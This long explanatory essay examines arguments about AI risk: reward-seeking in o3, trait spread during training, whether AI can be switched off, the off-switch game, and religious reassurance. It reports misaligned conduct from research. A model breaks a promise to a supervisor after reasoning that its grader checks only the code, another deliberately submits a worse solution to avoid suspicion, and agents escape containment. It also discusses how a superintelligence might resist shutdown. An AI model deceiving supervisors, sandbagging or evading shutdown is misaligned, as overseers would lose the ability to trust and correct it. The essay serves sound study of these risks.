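Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, studied reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). A reward-seeking model adjusts its behaviour to whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work during reinforcement learning. The researchers changed what a model believed before testing it.

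Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what developers want, so a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If both copies wrote code in the style they associated with the grader, the grader's preferences influenced them more than the leadership's did. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

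The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership.

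They then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, even though using it would let the model finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
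| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any of the documents, so it didn't learn to lie from them. It could also keep a promise when it expected honesty to score well. A second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that the grader would only check whether the code worked, it made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it was striking, but it is an unusually clear case of a system knowing what people want and doing something else. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect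 score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A model does not have to enjoy reward or want power to be unsafe. One participant in the forum debate on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubted that o3 would seize control of its own reward signal if it could. He thought it was more that o3 wanted to solve the task in certain coding situations. That is much less alarming than a desire for world domination, but he still expected a stronger version of the same tendency to make reinforcement learning unsafe.

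The evidence comes mostly from short programming tasks and from one training run, and the public never used these versions of o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, also failed to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have differed in some way that matters. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could just mean that the documents were poor.

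A better check on the method came from two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original version of one model and 86 in the version that cheated. For the other model, the shift was 2 points in the original version and 15 in the version that cheated. The documents never mentioned cheating, so learning to cheat seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

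### How a trait spreads without anyone choosing it

LeCun and Zador's argument relied on the fact that AI never evolved. But reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in one respect: whatever goes with success becomes more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe this. In its simplest form:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success

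Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. Suppose that a model starts half of its attempts by working out how the grader will score them. These attempts succeed 60% of the time and the rest 40%, so the average success rate is 50% and the covariance between working out the scoring and succeeding is 0.05. Real training is messier, but if it made each kind of attempt more common in exact proportion to its success rate, the share of attempts that start this way would rise by 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10 percentage points, to 60%. After ten rounds it would be about 98%.

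A trait can spread even if the grader never rewards it. In one of the paper's experiments, a very simple simulated model chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Its reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The researchers also gave the actions a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. In a language model, a confident tone might spread this way if good answers happened to sound confident.

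Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. The framework is meant to help find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

Training might favour attention to the grader over some narrower habit because the tasks are varied. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them gets strengthened about 1% of the time, while working out what the grader rewards can help with all of them. *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare. Real training may not work the same way.

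This casts doubt on the hope that broad training will remove bad goals. Varied training should weaken crude habits such as hoarding keys, as Thorstad expects, but it may strengthen the habit of pleasing the grader. Training can also spread good traits, so honest behaviour should become more common if honesty reliably earns more reward than lying. But training does not favour real kindness over a convincing imitation when the grader can't tell them apart.

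## Could we just switch it off?

Even if training gives an AI the wrong goals, people might stop it before it does much harm. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this argument in Stockholm in 2016 when asked about the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. "Don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" he said, according to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk*. He then described a race in which people turned off one computer after another while the AI moved itself to the next. "It's a movie," he said, and the state of the earth did not support any such scenario.

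He was right about the world of 2016, when nobody had to run the race yet, but he gave no reason to think that people would win it.

Schmidt later changed his mind. Swoboda and colleagues note that by 2023 he was describing AI as an existential risk, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it. In December 2024 he told ABC News that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). When the interviewer asked whether such a system could counter attempts to unplug it, Schmidt didn't answer the question, but said that, in theory, somebody had better have a hand on the plug (Futurism, *The technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions*).

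By his own test, it may soon be time to think about unplugging AI. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) describes models teaching themselves to be more capable as "ever closer to reality". In 2016 he gave the off switch as a reason for calm, but by 2024 he thought somebody needed to be responsible for it. One executive's change of mind proves little about AI, and many people still hold his earlier view, including the 35% of experts in Field's survey who agreed that we can always turn AI off.

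### Checkpoints on the way to disaster

In a fuller version of the argument, the AI needs people to keep it running, so safety doesn't depend on a last-minute rescue. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that somebody builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task. They argue that if it killed people it would soon stop running, because human workers mine the metals, build the power stations and chip factories, and lay the internet cables it needs. In their view, it would have the same interest in preserving humanity that humanity has in preserving the plants that produce oxygen.

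According to Richards and colleagues, an AI could do without people only if the whole supply chain were automated. Each major step towards automation would give people a chance to reconsider, and they expect the steps to come slowly because robots improve more slowly than software. They also argue that a superintelligence that controlled weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people, but that governments would have to build autonomous weapons of that kind, and everyone else could try to stop them.

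Steven Pinker wrote that one can always imagine a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", and that the simple way to deal with it is to decide at the start not to build one.

The point about dependence is a good one, and people who worry about AI often pass over it. It gives an AI with long-term plans a strong reason not to kill everyone soon, but no reason to leave people in charge. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved and still held power over them. An AI that planned badly, or cared only about the next week, might also do enormous damage without considering who would maintain its power supply.

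Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building the AI, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
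3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent a disaster by making the right decisions. That isn't enough reason not to worry, because people often fail to do what they can do. For example, most drivers who hit a wall had working brakes. To be reassuring, the argument also needs the premise that people will use at least one of their opportunities in time.

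Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after, and they have little faith in the later ones. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and find unknown flaws in the software that protects banks and armies. If it could break into weapons systems, nobody would need to give it access. It would also expect people to try to shut it down, so it could keep copies of itself in many places or threaten to do damage if anyone tried.

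Much of this follows from the definition. If a system is far better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning, then people are unlikely to outwit it. The definition doesn't show that such a system will exist, or that it would quickly turn its cleverness into physical power. It also has little bearing on the less capable systems that will probably come first. Some of those may be able to do serious harm but still be easy to stop, and stopping them would give people practice.

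Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but it requires developers to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous. That is hard because new models have had abilities their developers did not predict, and tools for examining a model's inner workings can give plausible but wrong explanations. Pinker's advice not to build a Doomsday Computer has the same difficulty, since a dangerous project won't be labelled as one.

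Switching AI off also requires rival developers to hold back together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues infer that laboratories can't be relied on to act responsibly when the stakes are highest. That worry is reasonable, but the letter is weak evidence for it, because a company that saw no immediate danger in 2023 might behave differently after a frightening accident. By June 2026 Anthropic wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*), though preparing for a slowdown is still far from agreeing to one.

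Automation of the economy has a different problem as a checkpoint, because nobody will ever decide on it as a whole. One firm automates a warehouse and another its accounts department, each for sensible reasons, and nobody meets to consider whether to continue. Richards and colleagues expect humanity to know in advance when the risk is becoming credible. That is plausible for a weapons programme, which a government has to approve, but much less plausible for a trend made up of thousands of small purchases.

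### What a working off switch requires

Turning off a laptop takes one finger. Turning off an AI system that has gone wrong takes more:

1. Somebody notices that the system is doing something dangerous.
2. The people responsible agree that the danger justifies stopping it.
3. They have the authority and the technical means to stop it.
4. The shutdown reaches every copy.
5. People can bear the cost of doing without the system.

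If each of the five conditions had, say, a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the switch to work 99 times in 100, each condition would need a chance of about 99.8%.

People may get more than one chance to switch a system off. If two attempts were independent and each had a 59% chance of success, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because whatever hid the problem the first time may hide it again, and a capable system could learn from a failed attempt to stop it.

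It is easy to notice when a system crashes or writes nonsense, but hard to notice bad behaviour when the system is competent and what it does looks like ordinary work, or when it behaves well only while someone is watching. Schmidt himself came to expect this difficulty. In a Harvard talk quoted in *Eric Schmidt on recursive self improvement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted that computers would start talking to each other, probably in a language people can't understand. People who can't follow the conversation are less likely to notice bad behaviour.

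Agreement may be even harder to reach. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most respected researchers in the field, assess the risk so differently that one of them must be fundamentally wrong. In an emergency, one engineer might see evidence of a plot where another, looking at the same records, sees a software bug. People can expect blame for stopping a valuable service over a bug, but probably not for waiting an hour for more evidence.

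The access, authority and willingness needed to stop a system may also be split between different people. An engineer may know how to do it but need permission from an executive who is asleep. A government may have the legal authority but no access to the computers, particularly if they are abroad. If criminals are running the system, the people who can most easily switch it off don't want to.

Copying also makes a model harder to switch off. A trained model is a file that can be copied quickly, and once a developer has published it for anyone to download, the developer can't recall every copy. But a copy does nothing until it runs on suitable chips, and the largest models need a great many. Those chips are mostly in data centres, whose owners can cut the power without knowing anything about the model. So people would have advantages in Schmidt's race, at least against a system too large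 to hide on ordinary computers.

The harm from switching off an AI system is easy to overlook because it is small at first and grows as people come to depend on the system. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance supply and demand on its grid. The system does this better than the human operators did, so over the next five years the company phases out their jobs and adds more solar farms and batteries than people could coordinate by hand. Then one January, the system does something alarming. Switching it off might cut power to hospitals, water pumps and millions of heaters, while leaving it on might turn out to be harmless, so a sensible manager could decide to wait.

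Swoboda and colleagues imagine a superintelligence working its way into power grids and financial networks until removing it would disrupt society. The electricity company becomes that dependent on AI without any scheming by the AI, because relying on it saves money. Richards and colleagues are right that AI depends on people, but people can also come to depend on AI, and whichever side can last longer without the other has the advantage.

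### The off-switch game

Switching a machine off is easier if it doesn't resist. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let people do this. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason not to, as the instrumental convergence thesis holds. The paper proposes building a machine that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. If the person reaches for the switch, the machine has evidence that it is making a mistake, and so has a reason to let itself be switched off.

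In the game, the machine is considering an action and moves first. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person objects, they switch the machine off. The action's value is whatever it is worth to the person, and being off has a value of 0.

Suppose the machine believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Its options have these expected values:

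- Acting at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a perfect judge: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The machine would lose 2 points by disabling its off switch, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

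People make mistakes, though. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.1 × *e* × (−20) = 9 − 11*e*

Deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, where *e* is the chance that the person is wrong, and acting is worth 7, so deferring is better only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the person is wrong one time in ten, deferring is worth 7.9 and the machine still defers, but if they are wrong one time in four, it is worth 6.25 and the machine does better by ignoring them.

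The threshold depends heavily on how confident the machine is. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability that the action is good changes.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

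This isn't a bad thing if the machine is right to be so confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But people most need the switch when the machine is confident and wrong.

A larger possible loss gives the machine more reason to defer. If it is 99.9% confident but the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −20, it should defer to anyone who errs less than about 9% of the time. A machine that took a small chance of catastrophe seriously would therefore tolerate a good deal of human error, provided it recognised that chance.

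A fixed error rate is also a crude picture of people, who tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which the person is less likely to make a mistake the more it would cost. When the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the machine's best alternative is

σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

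Here *r* is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the machine. Uncertainty about the action's value gives the machine a reason to defer only if the person is more likely to approve an action the more valuable it is. If the person pressed the switch at random, *r* would be zero and the machine would gain nothing by deferring.

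Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes it less useful to its owner, especially when it has more actions to choose from. A company competing for customers would have some reason to sell an overconfident machine.

### Where the guarantee fails

The game assumes that the machine is trying to do what is best for the person. The concern is about systems that aren't, so the theorem can't show that a misaligned system would accept shutdown. Developers could use it to build a different kind of system, and the question is how precisely they would have to get the design right.

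*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests this with a programming error. In its example, the machine's formula for human values has a 10% chance of containing a plus sign where there should be a minus. In half of those cases, the machine rates an outcome worth −50 to the person as excellent and ignores the order to shut down. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points the machine could earn at best. The machine is uncertain about what the person wants, as the theorem requires, but it treats the formula as certain.

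Carey then made the machine obey any shutdown order automatically. The expected value rose to +0.9, but the danger returned if the machine could bypass the point where people could press the button. A large reward for shutting down made even a properly working machine shut down. Carey also tried compensating the machine for whatever it would lose by shutting down, but even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button made this fail. He argued that safety should depend on something small that engineers can verify, such as a single shutdown component, rather than on everything the machine believes and values being correct.

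The game also assumes that asking takes none of the person's time and causes no delay. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results need this assumption, according to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). In the worked example, consulting even a perfect judge adds only 2 points, so the machine should act alone if taking up the person's time and waiting for an answer would lose more than 2 points. An AI agent that takes thousands of small actions a day couldn't ask about each one.

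Garber and colleagues examined what happens when the machine knows things that the person doesn't. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version its code was written for. Both are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

| Computer | Old code | New code |
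| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for approval, the person does best to approve the code on a new computer and refuse it on an old one, which earns an average of 1 point. If the machine runs old code without asking and waits only for new code, the average rises to 1.75. So a machine that completely shares the goals of a perfectly rational person does better by sometimes bypassing the switch.

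Here the machine could tell the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues found that full communication lets the machine always defer, but that limited communication can make it defer less, as can giving the person more information. The machine bypasses the person for the person's benefit, so it isn't hostile. But an operator who sees a system avoiding its off switch can't easily tell whether it is being helpful.

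The theorem also requires the machine to read the person correctly. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant called Rob that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob assigns equal probability to every value the hotel could have for her, from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking her first is worth 40.5, so Rob gains very little by asking. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she really wants, Rob does better to book without asking. People mislead others and themselves about their preferences, so the chance could easily be higher than that.

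Neth adds that a machine might not value learning about people's preferences at all, for instance if its designers made it especially averse to being misled. His most damaging point is that once Rob allows for misleading answers, whether it defers depends on its starting beliefs. The game was attractive because a machine that always deferred wouldn't need human values written down as a formula, which nobody knows how to do. Giving Rob the right starting beliefs is presumably just as hard. Neth accepts that Rob might still defer most of the time, which would be good enough for hotels but not for a decision that nobody could reverse.

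Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another gap. A machine that can learn about the person's wishes in some other way might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this warning and limits the original result to machines with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people.

Other researchers have tried to make machines indifferent to when they stop. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. He proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between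 outcomes that last equally long. A trading agent trained this way would prefer to earn more before a shutdown on Friday, but it would have no preference between stopping on Friday and stopping a month later, so it would have no reason to spend money on staying switched on. Researchers don't yet know whether a very capable system can be trained to have such preferences.

These results are about idealised agents. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the game, so the mathematics doesn't predict whether those models would accept being switched off.

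### Stopping today's systems

In tests, models have sometimes acted against their own shutdown or monitoring. Moody (2026), in *recursive self-improvement*, counts three major incidents in which AI agents escaped the software meant to contain them. These incidents show that people can't assume a system will stay where its developers put it. They don't show that the agents wanted to survive, and Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue".

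People can usually stop today's AI systems. Companies run the most capable models on their own or rented computers, and can cut off a customer or shut down an agent or a whole model. People supply the electricity, repairs and new chips these systems need, and most of the world could still manage without AI. Being able to switch off current AI is a good reason not to expect it to cause human extinction, but a much weaker reason not to expect harm that happens before anyone notices.

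How far this applies to advanced AI depends on choices people are making now. Operators can settle in advance who may stop a system and on what evidence. They can keep the switch out of the system's reach and limit where copies run. They can also practise working without the system. An electricity company that runs its grid by hand for one day every year will know what turning the AI off disrupts, and will still employ people who can run the grid without it.

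## Will God or the natural order prevent a disaster?

Some people are calm about advanced AI because they expect protection that doesn't depend on human action. Some trust God not to permit humanity's destruction, or believe that only a being with a soul can think. Others assume that nature keeps humans dominant, or feel that the world is too fair to let that happen. An atheist can hold either of the last two beliefs, and many religious people hold none of the four.

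### Would God permit it?

Speaking about climate change at a public meeting in 2017, the US congressman Tim Walberg said he believed in a God much bigger than us, and that "if there's a real problem, he can take care of it." Kane and Perry quote him as an example of a view they often find among evangelical pastors and Republican lawmakers (*Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth’s Future Saps Their Concern*, 2024). In a 2019 statement of principles on AI, evangelical leaders similarly wrote that "we do not fear what is to come", because they believed that nothing people create can thwart God's plan or replace humanity as the bearers of his image.

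As an argument, this comes to:

1. God can prevent humanity's destruction.
2. God wants humanity to survive.
3. God will make sure that it does, whatever people do.

It follows that AI will not destroy humanity, no matter who builds it or how badly it turns out, and few other reassurances are this broad.

But the conclusion rules out only destruction. William Wolfe, a Southern Baptist activist whom Kane and Perry also quote, wrote that "God has promised that the earth will never again be destroyed". In Genesis, God makes this promise after a flood that only eight people survive, and the disaster he rules out is another flood. Humanity also survived the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population in about five years. A disaster that killed the same share of the world's population today would kill more than two and a half billion people without destroying humanity.

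Many people who believe God is in control still expect terrible things to happen. According to an article from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation, God "even intends horrible disasters for our good", and humans are still to blame for the world's troubles. In *God and Climate Change*, Oord (2024) reports with disapproval that the pastor John MacArthur called the earth "a disposable planet".

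The words "whatever people do" are the hardest part to defend from within these traditions. Ancient philosophers discussed similar reasoning, known as the idle argument: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover by calling the doctor.

The Book of Acts has a story with the same moral. During a storm at sea, an angel assures Paul that everyone on board will live, and Paul believes the promise. But when the sailors try to slip away in the lifeboat, he warns the soldiers that they can't be saved unless the sailors stay. The soldiers cut the boat loose, and everyone reaches land.

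Jewish and Muslim texts contain similar advice. In the Talmud, Rabbi Yannai says that nobody should stand in a dangerous place and count on a miracle, in case none comes. In a well-known hadith, a man asks Muhammad whether he should tie up his camel or leave it loose and trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God. Most forms of Buddhism have no creator who could promise to protect humanity. In one early discourse, the Buddha says that seven suns will eventually burn up the earth.

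Religious leaders who discuss AI mostly call for human responsibility too. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed document, in 2023, and Buddhist and other Asian religious leaders signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide for churches from the Southern Baptists' public-policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), says both that no technology catches God "off guard" and that people "bear a unique moral responsibility for the technologies we make and use".

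Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting human beings in the age of AI. In October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that he also said many of the right principles are already known and the world needs institutions to apply them. There would be little need for such institutions if God were going to prevent every disaster anyway.

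These leaders may well ease people's worry, since a person who trusts God can face a danger without dread. But they also say the danger deserves attention and ask people to act on it. Oord, a theologian, goes further and rejects the premise that God can control the world single-handedly. He thinks the future of the planet depends partly on human choices.

These arguments don't refute the belief that God has specifically revealed that machines will not destroy humanity. Past catastrophes don't count against that belief, because humanity survived all of them. An outsider can only ask how sure the believer is that they understood the revelation correctly. If each of the four links in the case for concern has a 50% chance of holding, the total risk is 6.25%. Someone who is 95% sure that God would step in at the last link still faces a risk of about 0.3%, and would have to be more than 98% sure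 to bring it below 0.1%.

A believer can still reasonably think human extinction is less likely than an atheist does, because a God who loves people and acts in history would be a reason for hope. How much less likely depends on the believer's theology. The same belief gives less reason to expect God to prevent disasters that people would survive.

### Can a machine think without a soul?

Another religious argument rejects the first link in the chain by claiming that machines can never be intelligent. Turing (1950) called it the theological objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and that God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think.

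Turing didn't accept any of this but tried to answer in theological terms. He argued that the objection limits God's power. God could surely give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, presumably one with a suitably improved brain, and he could do the same for a machine. People who built the machine would not be usurping God's role any more than parents do when they have children. Turing also recalled that in Galileo's time people cited Bible verses to prove that the earth stands still. (Another of his examples, a supposed Muslim doctrine that women have no souls, was simply wrong.)

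Turing's reply shows that God could give a machine a soul, but a believer can accept this and still hold that God has not done so. Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, defends the theological objection and describes Turing's refutation as "rapid (purported!)". The Galileo example is better because it applies to anyone who draws a conclusion about nature from a text. The reader may have misunderstood the text even if it is true.

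The outcome of this dispute hardly matters for reassurance, because the argument also needs the premise that a machine without a soul can't do great harm. If thinking requires a soul by definition, then machines that don't think already beat every human at chess. The ERLC can accept this. Its guide notes that AI "routinely performs tasks that were once considered defining aspects of human intelligence", and bases human dignity on what God says about people rather than on what they can do. Leo XIV also denies that AI is a person, but his conclusion isn't reassuring. He warned the scientists that giving AI legal personhood or rights could obscure the responsibility of the humans behind it.

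Turing suspected that the objection was popular for another reason. He wrote that people like to believe Man is superior to the rest of creation, and that if Man is *necessarily* superior, there is "no danger of him losing his commanding position". Turing may be right about people's motives, but those motives don't affect whether the objection is true.

### Does nature keep humans on top?

Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that plants exist for the sake of animals and animals for the sake of humans, since nature makes nothing without a purpose. In Genesis, God tells the first people to subdue the earth and rule over its creatures. According to LibreTexts' *Humans and Nature*, some religious traditions treat this mastery as a mandate of divine or natural law. A modern, less religious version of the argument is that nature keeps a balance with humans at the top and corrects whatever upsets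 it, so it will correct any AI that threatens to displace them.

A mandate to rule does not guarantee staying in power, and many kings who had one lost their thrones. In Genesis, the people God tells to rule the earth soon lose their home in Eden, and almost all of their descendants later drown in the flood.

The idea that nature corrects disturbances is partly true. When lynx become too numerous, they eat most of the hares, many lynx starve, and the hares recover. The hares recover only because lynx depend on them for food. AI's dependence on people might restrain it similarly, but only until machines could do the work that keeps it running.

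The natural order also does not keep any particular species dominant. Biologists usually estimate that more than 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct. After an asteroid ended the dominance of the dinosaurs, life on earth recovered, with mammals in many of their places. Neanderthals were among the cleverest animals on the planet, with large brains, tools and fire, but they died out about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Climate may have contributed to their disappearance.

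Species introduced to a new place can be especially hard to contain. In 1859 a settler in Australia released a small number of rabbits for hunting, and their descendants eventually numbered in the hundreds of millions. Few local predators or diseases could hold them back. Their numbers fell sharply only in the 1950s, after scientists released a virus that kills rabbits in order to control them.

Humanity's long survival is some evidence about how often older kinds of disasters happen, but it doesn't show that a law of nature protects humans from new kinds.

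### Is the world too just for that?

In a survey about AI, people who believe the world is just would be more likely to write "we don't deserve that" or "it can't end like this" than to state the belief directly. The argument is that people broadly get what they deserve and humanity doesn't deserve destruction, so humanity will escape it.

The Bible contains both a defence and a rejection of this idea. When Job loses his children, his wealth and his health, his friend Eliphaz asks him whether any innocent person has ever perished. At the end of the book, God tells Eliphaz that he and his friends have not spoken the truth. In the Gospel of Luke, Jesus mentions eighteen people who died when a tower fell on them, and denies that they were guiltier than anyone else in Jerusalem. Hindu and Buddhist teachings about karma hold that actions eventually have fitting results, but those results may come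 in another life, so karma does not guarantee that humanity will avoid disaster in this one.

Even a perfectly just world might not be reassuring. If a company released a dangerous system after ignoring its own engineers' warnings, justice would require a bad result for the company. The argument would therefore have to show that the world protects careless people as well as innocent ones. A disaster would also kill children, as earthquakes and plagues always have, even though children don't deserve it.

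Belief in a just world may still influence how people respond to warnings. In a 1966 experiment by Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons, women watched a fellow student apparently receive painful electric shocks. Those who couldn't stop the shocks tended to think less of her, perhaps because that made her suffering seem less unfair. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in 2011 that dire messages about global warming made people with a strong belief in a just world more sceptical that it was happening. Their two studies were small, and nobody appears to have repeated them with warnings about AI. If the result is right, a warning that describes innocent people dying may lead some readers to deny the danger, and one that includes a solution should persuade them better.

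### Are religious people calmer about AI?

*God or the Machine* (2026) found that more religious people tended to be more anxious about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. Among 411 religious Americans, the more religious were more inclined to see AI as a threat. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if faith reassured people about AI.

The direction of the link is clearer than its strength. A correlation of only about 0.06 would be statistically significant in a sample of 1,021, as would one of about 0.1 in a sample of 411, so a significant link could still be very weak. The researchers in the American study examined three possible explanations: moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his image, and an aversion to "playing God". The last is easy to find in religious writing. The Adventist Church's *God, Humanity and AI* observes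 that many religions could consider it blasphemous to try to transcend weakness and death without submitting to God.

Other studies have more mixed results. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate feelings about AI, slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most intense feelings. Travis M.'s study found that religiosity made no difference to Americans' concern. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 48% of practising American Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth and 65% were concerned about it starting to replace God.

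Automation may also make people less religious. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* links automation with falling religiosity and supports the idea with an experiment. If living and working among machines makes people both less religious and more comfortable with AI, religious people will seem more anxious about AI even if their faith isn't the cause.

So religion in general doesn't seem to make people calm about AI. But none of these results tests the specific belief in divine protection. A person can think that building AI offends God and still be sure that God will prevent a disaster.

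### What happens when people hear that God is in control

The best evidence on that belief concerns climate change. About four in ten Americans agreed in 2014 that God would not allow humans to destroy the earth, according to ATTN's *4 in 10 Americans Believe That God Won't Allow Humans to Destroy* (2014). Yet only 2% of climate sceptics gave God's control as the reason for their scepticism. Similarly, far more people accept the off-switch argument when they read it than mention it unprompted. The absence of God from the 2023 comments about AI therefore may not mean that few people hold the belief.

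In a survey of 5,321 Americans, Kane and Perry found that people who agreed more strongly with the same statement were less concerned about climate change, even after allowing for religion, politics and other characteristics. Allowing for politics is important because *An (Un)Holy Trinity* found that believers' lower distress about the climate disappeared once political orientation was taken into account. *Divine attribution* (2023) concludes that earlier reports of religious effects were "not wrong, but overstated".

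Kane and Perry therefore ran an experiment with 3,333 American adults and registered their plan in advance. They randomly assigned people to read one of two invented articles or nothing. One article reported a consensus among religious scholars that God, not humanity, controls the earth's future. The other was almost identical but said that humanity controls it.

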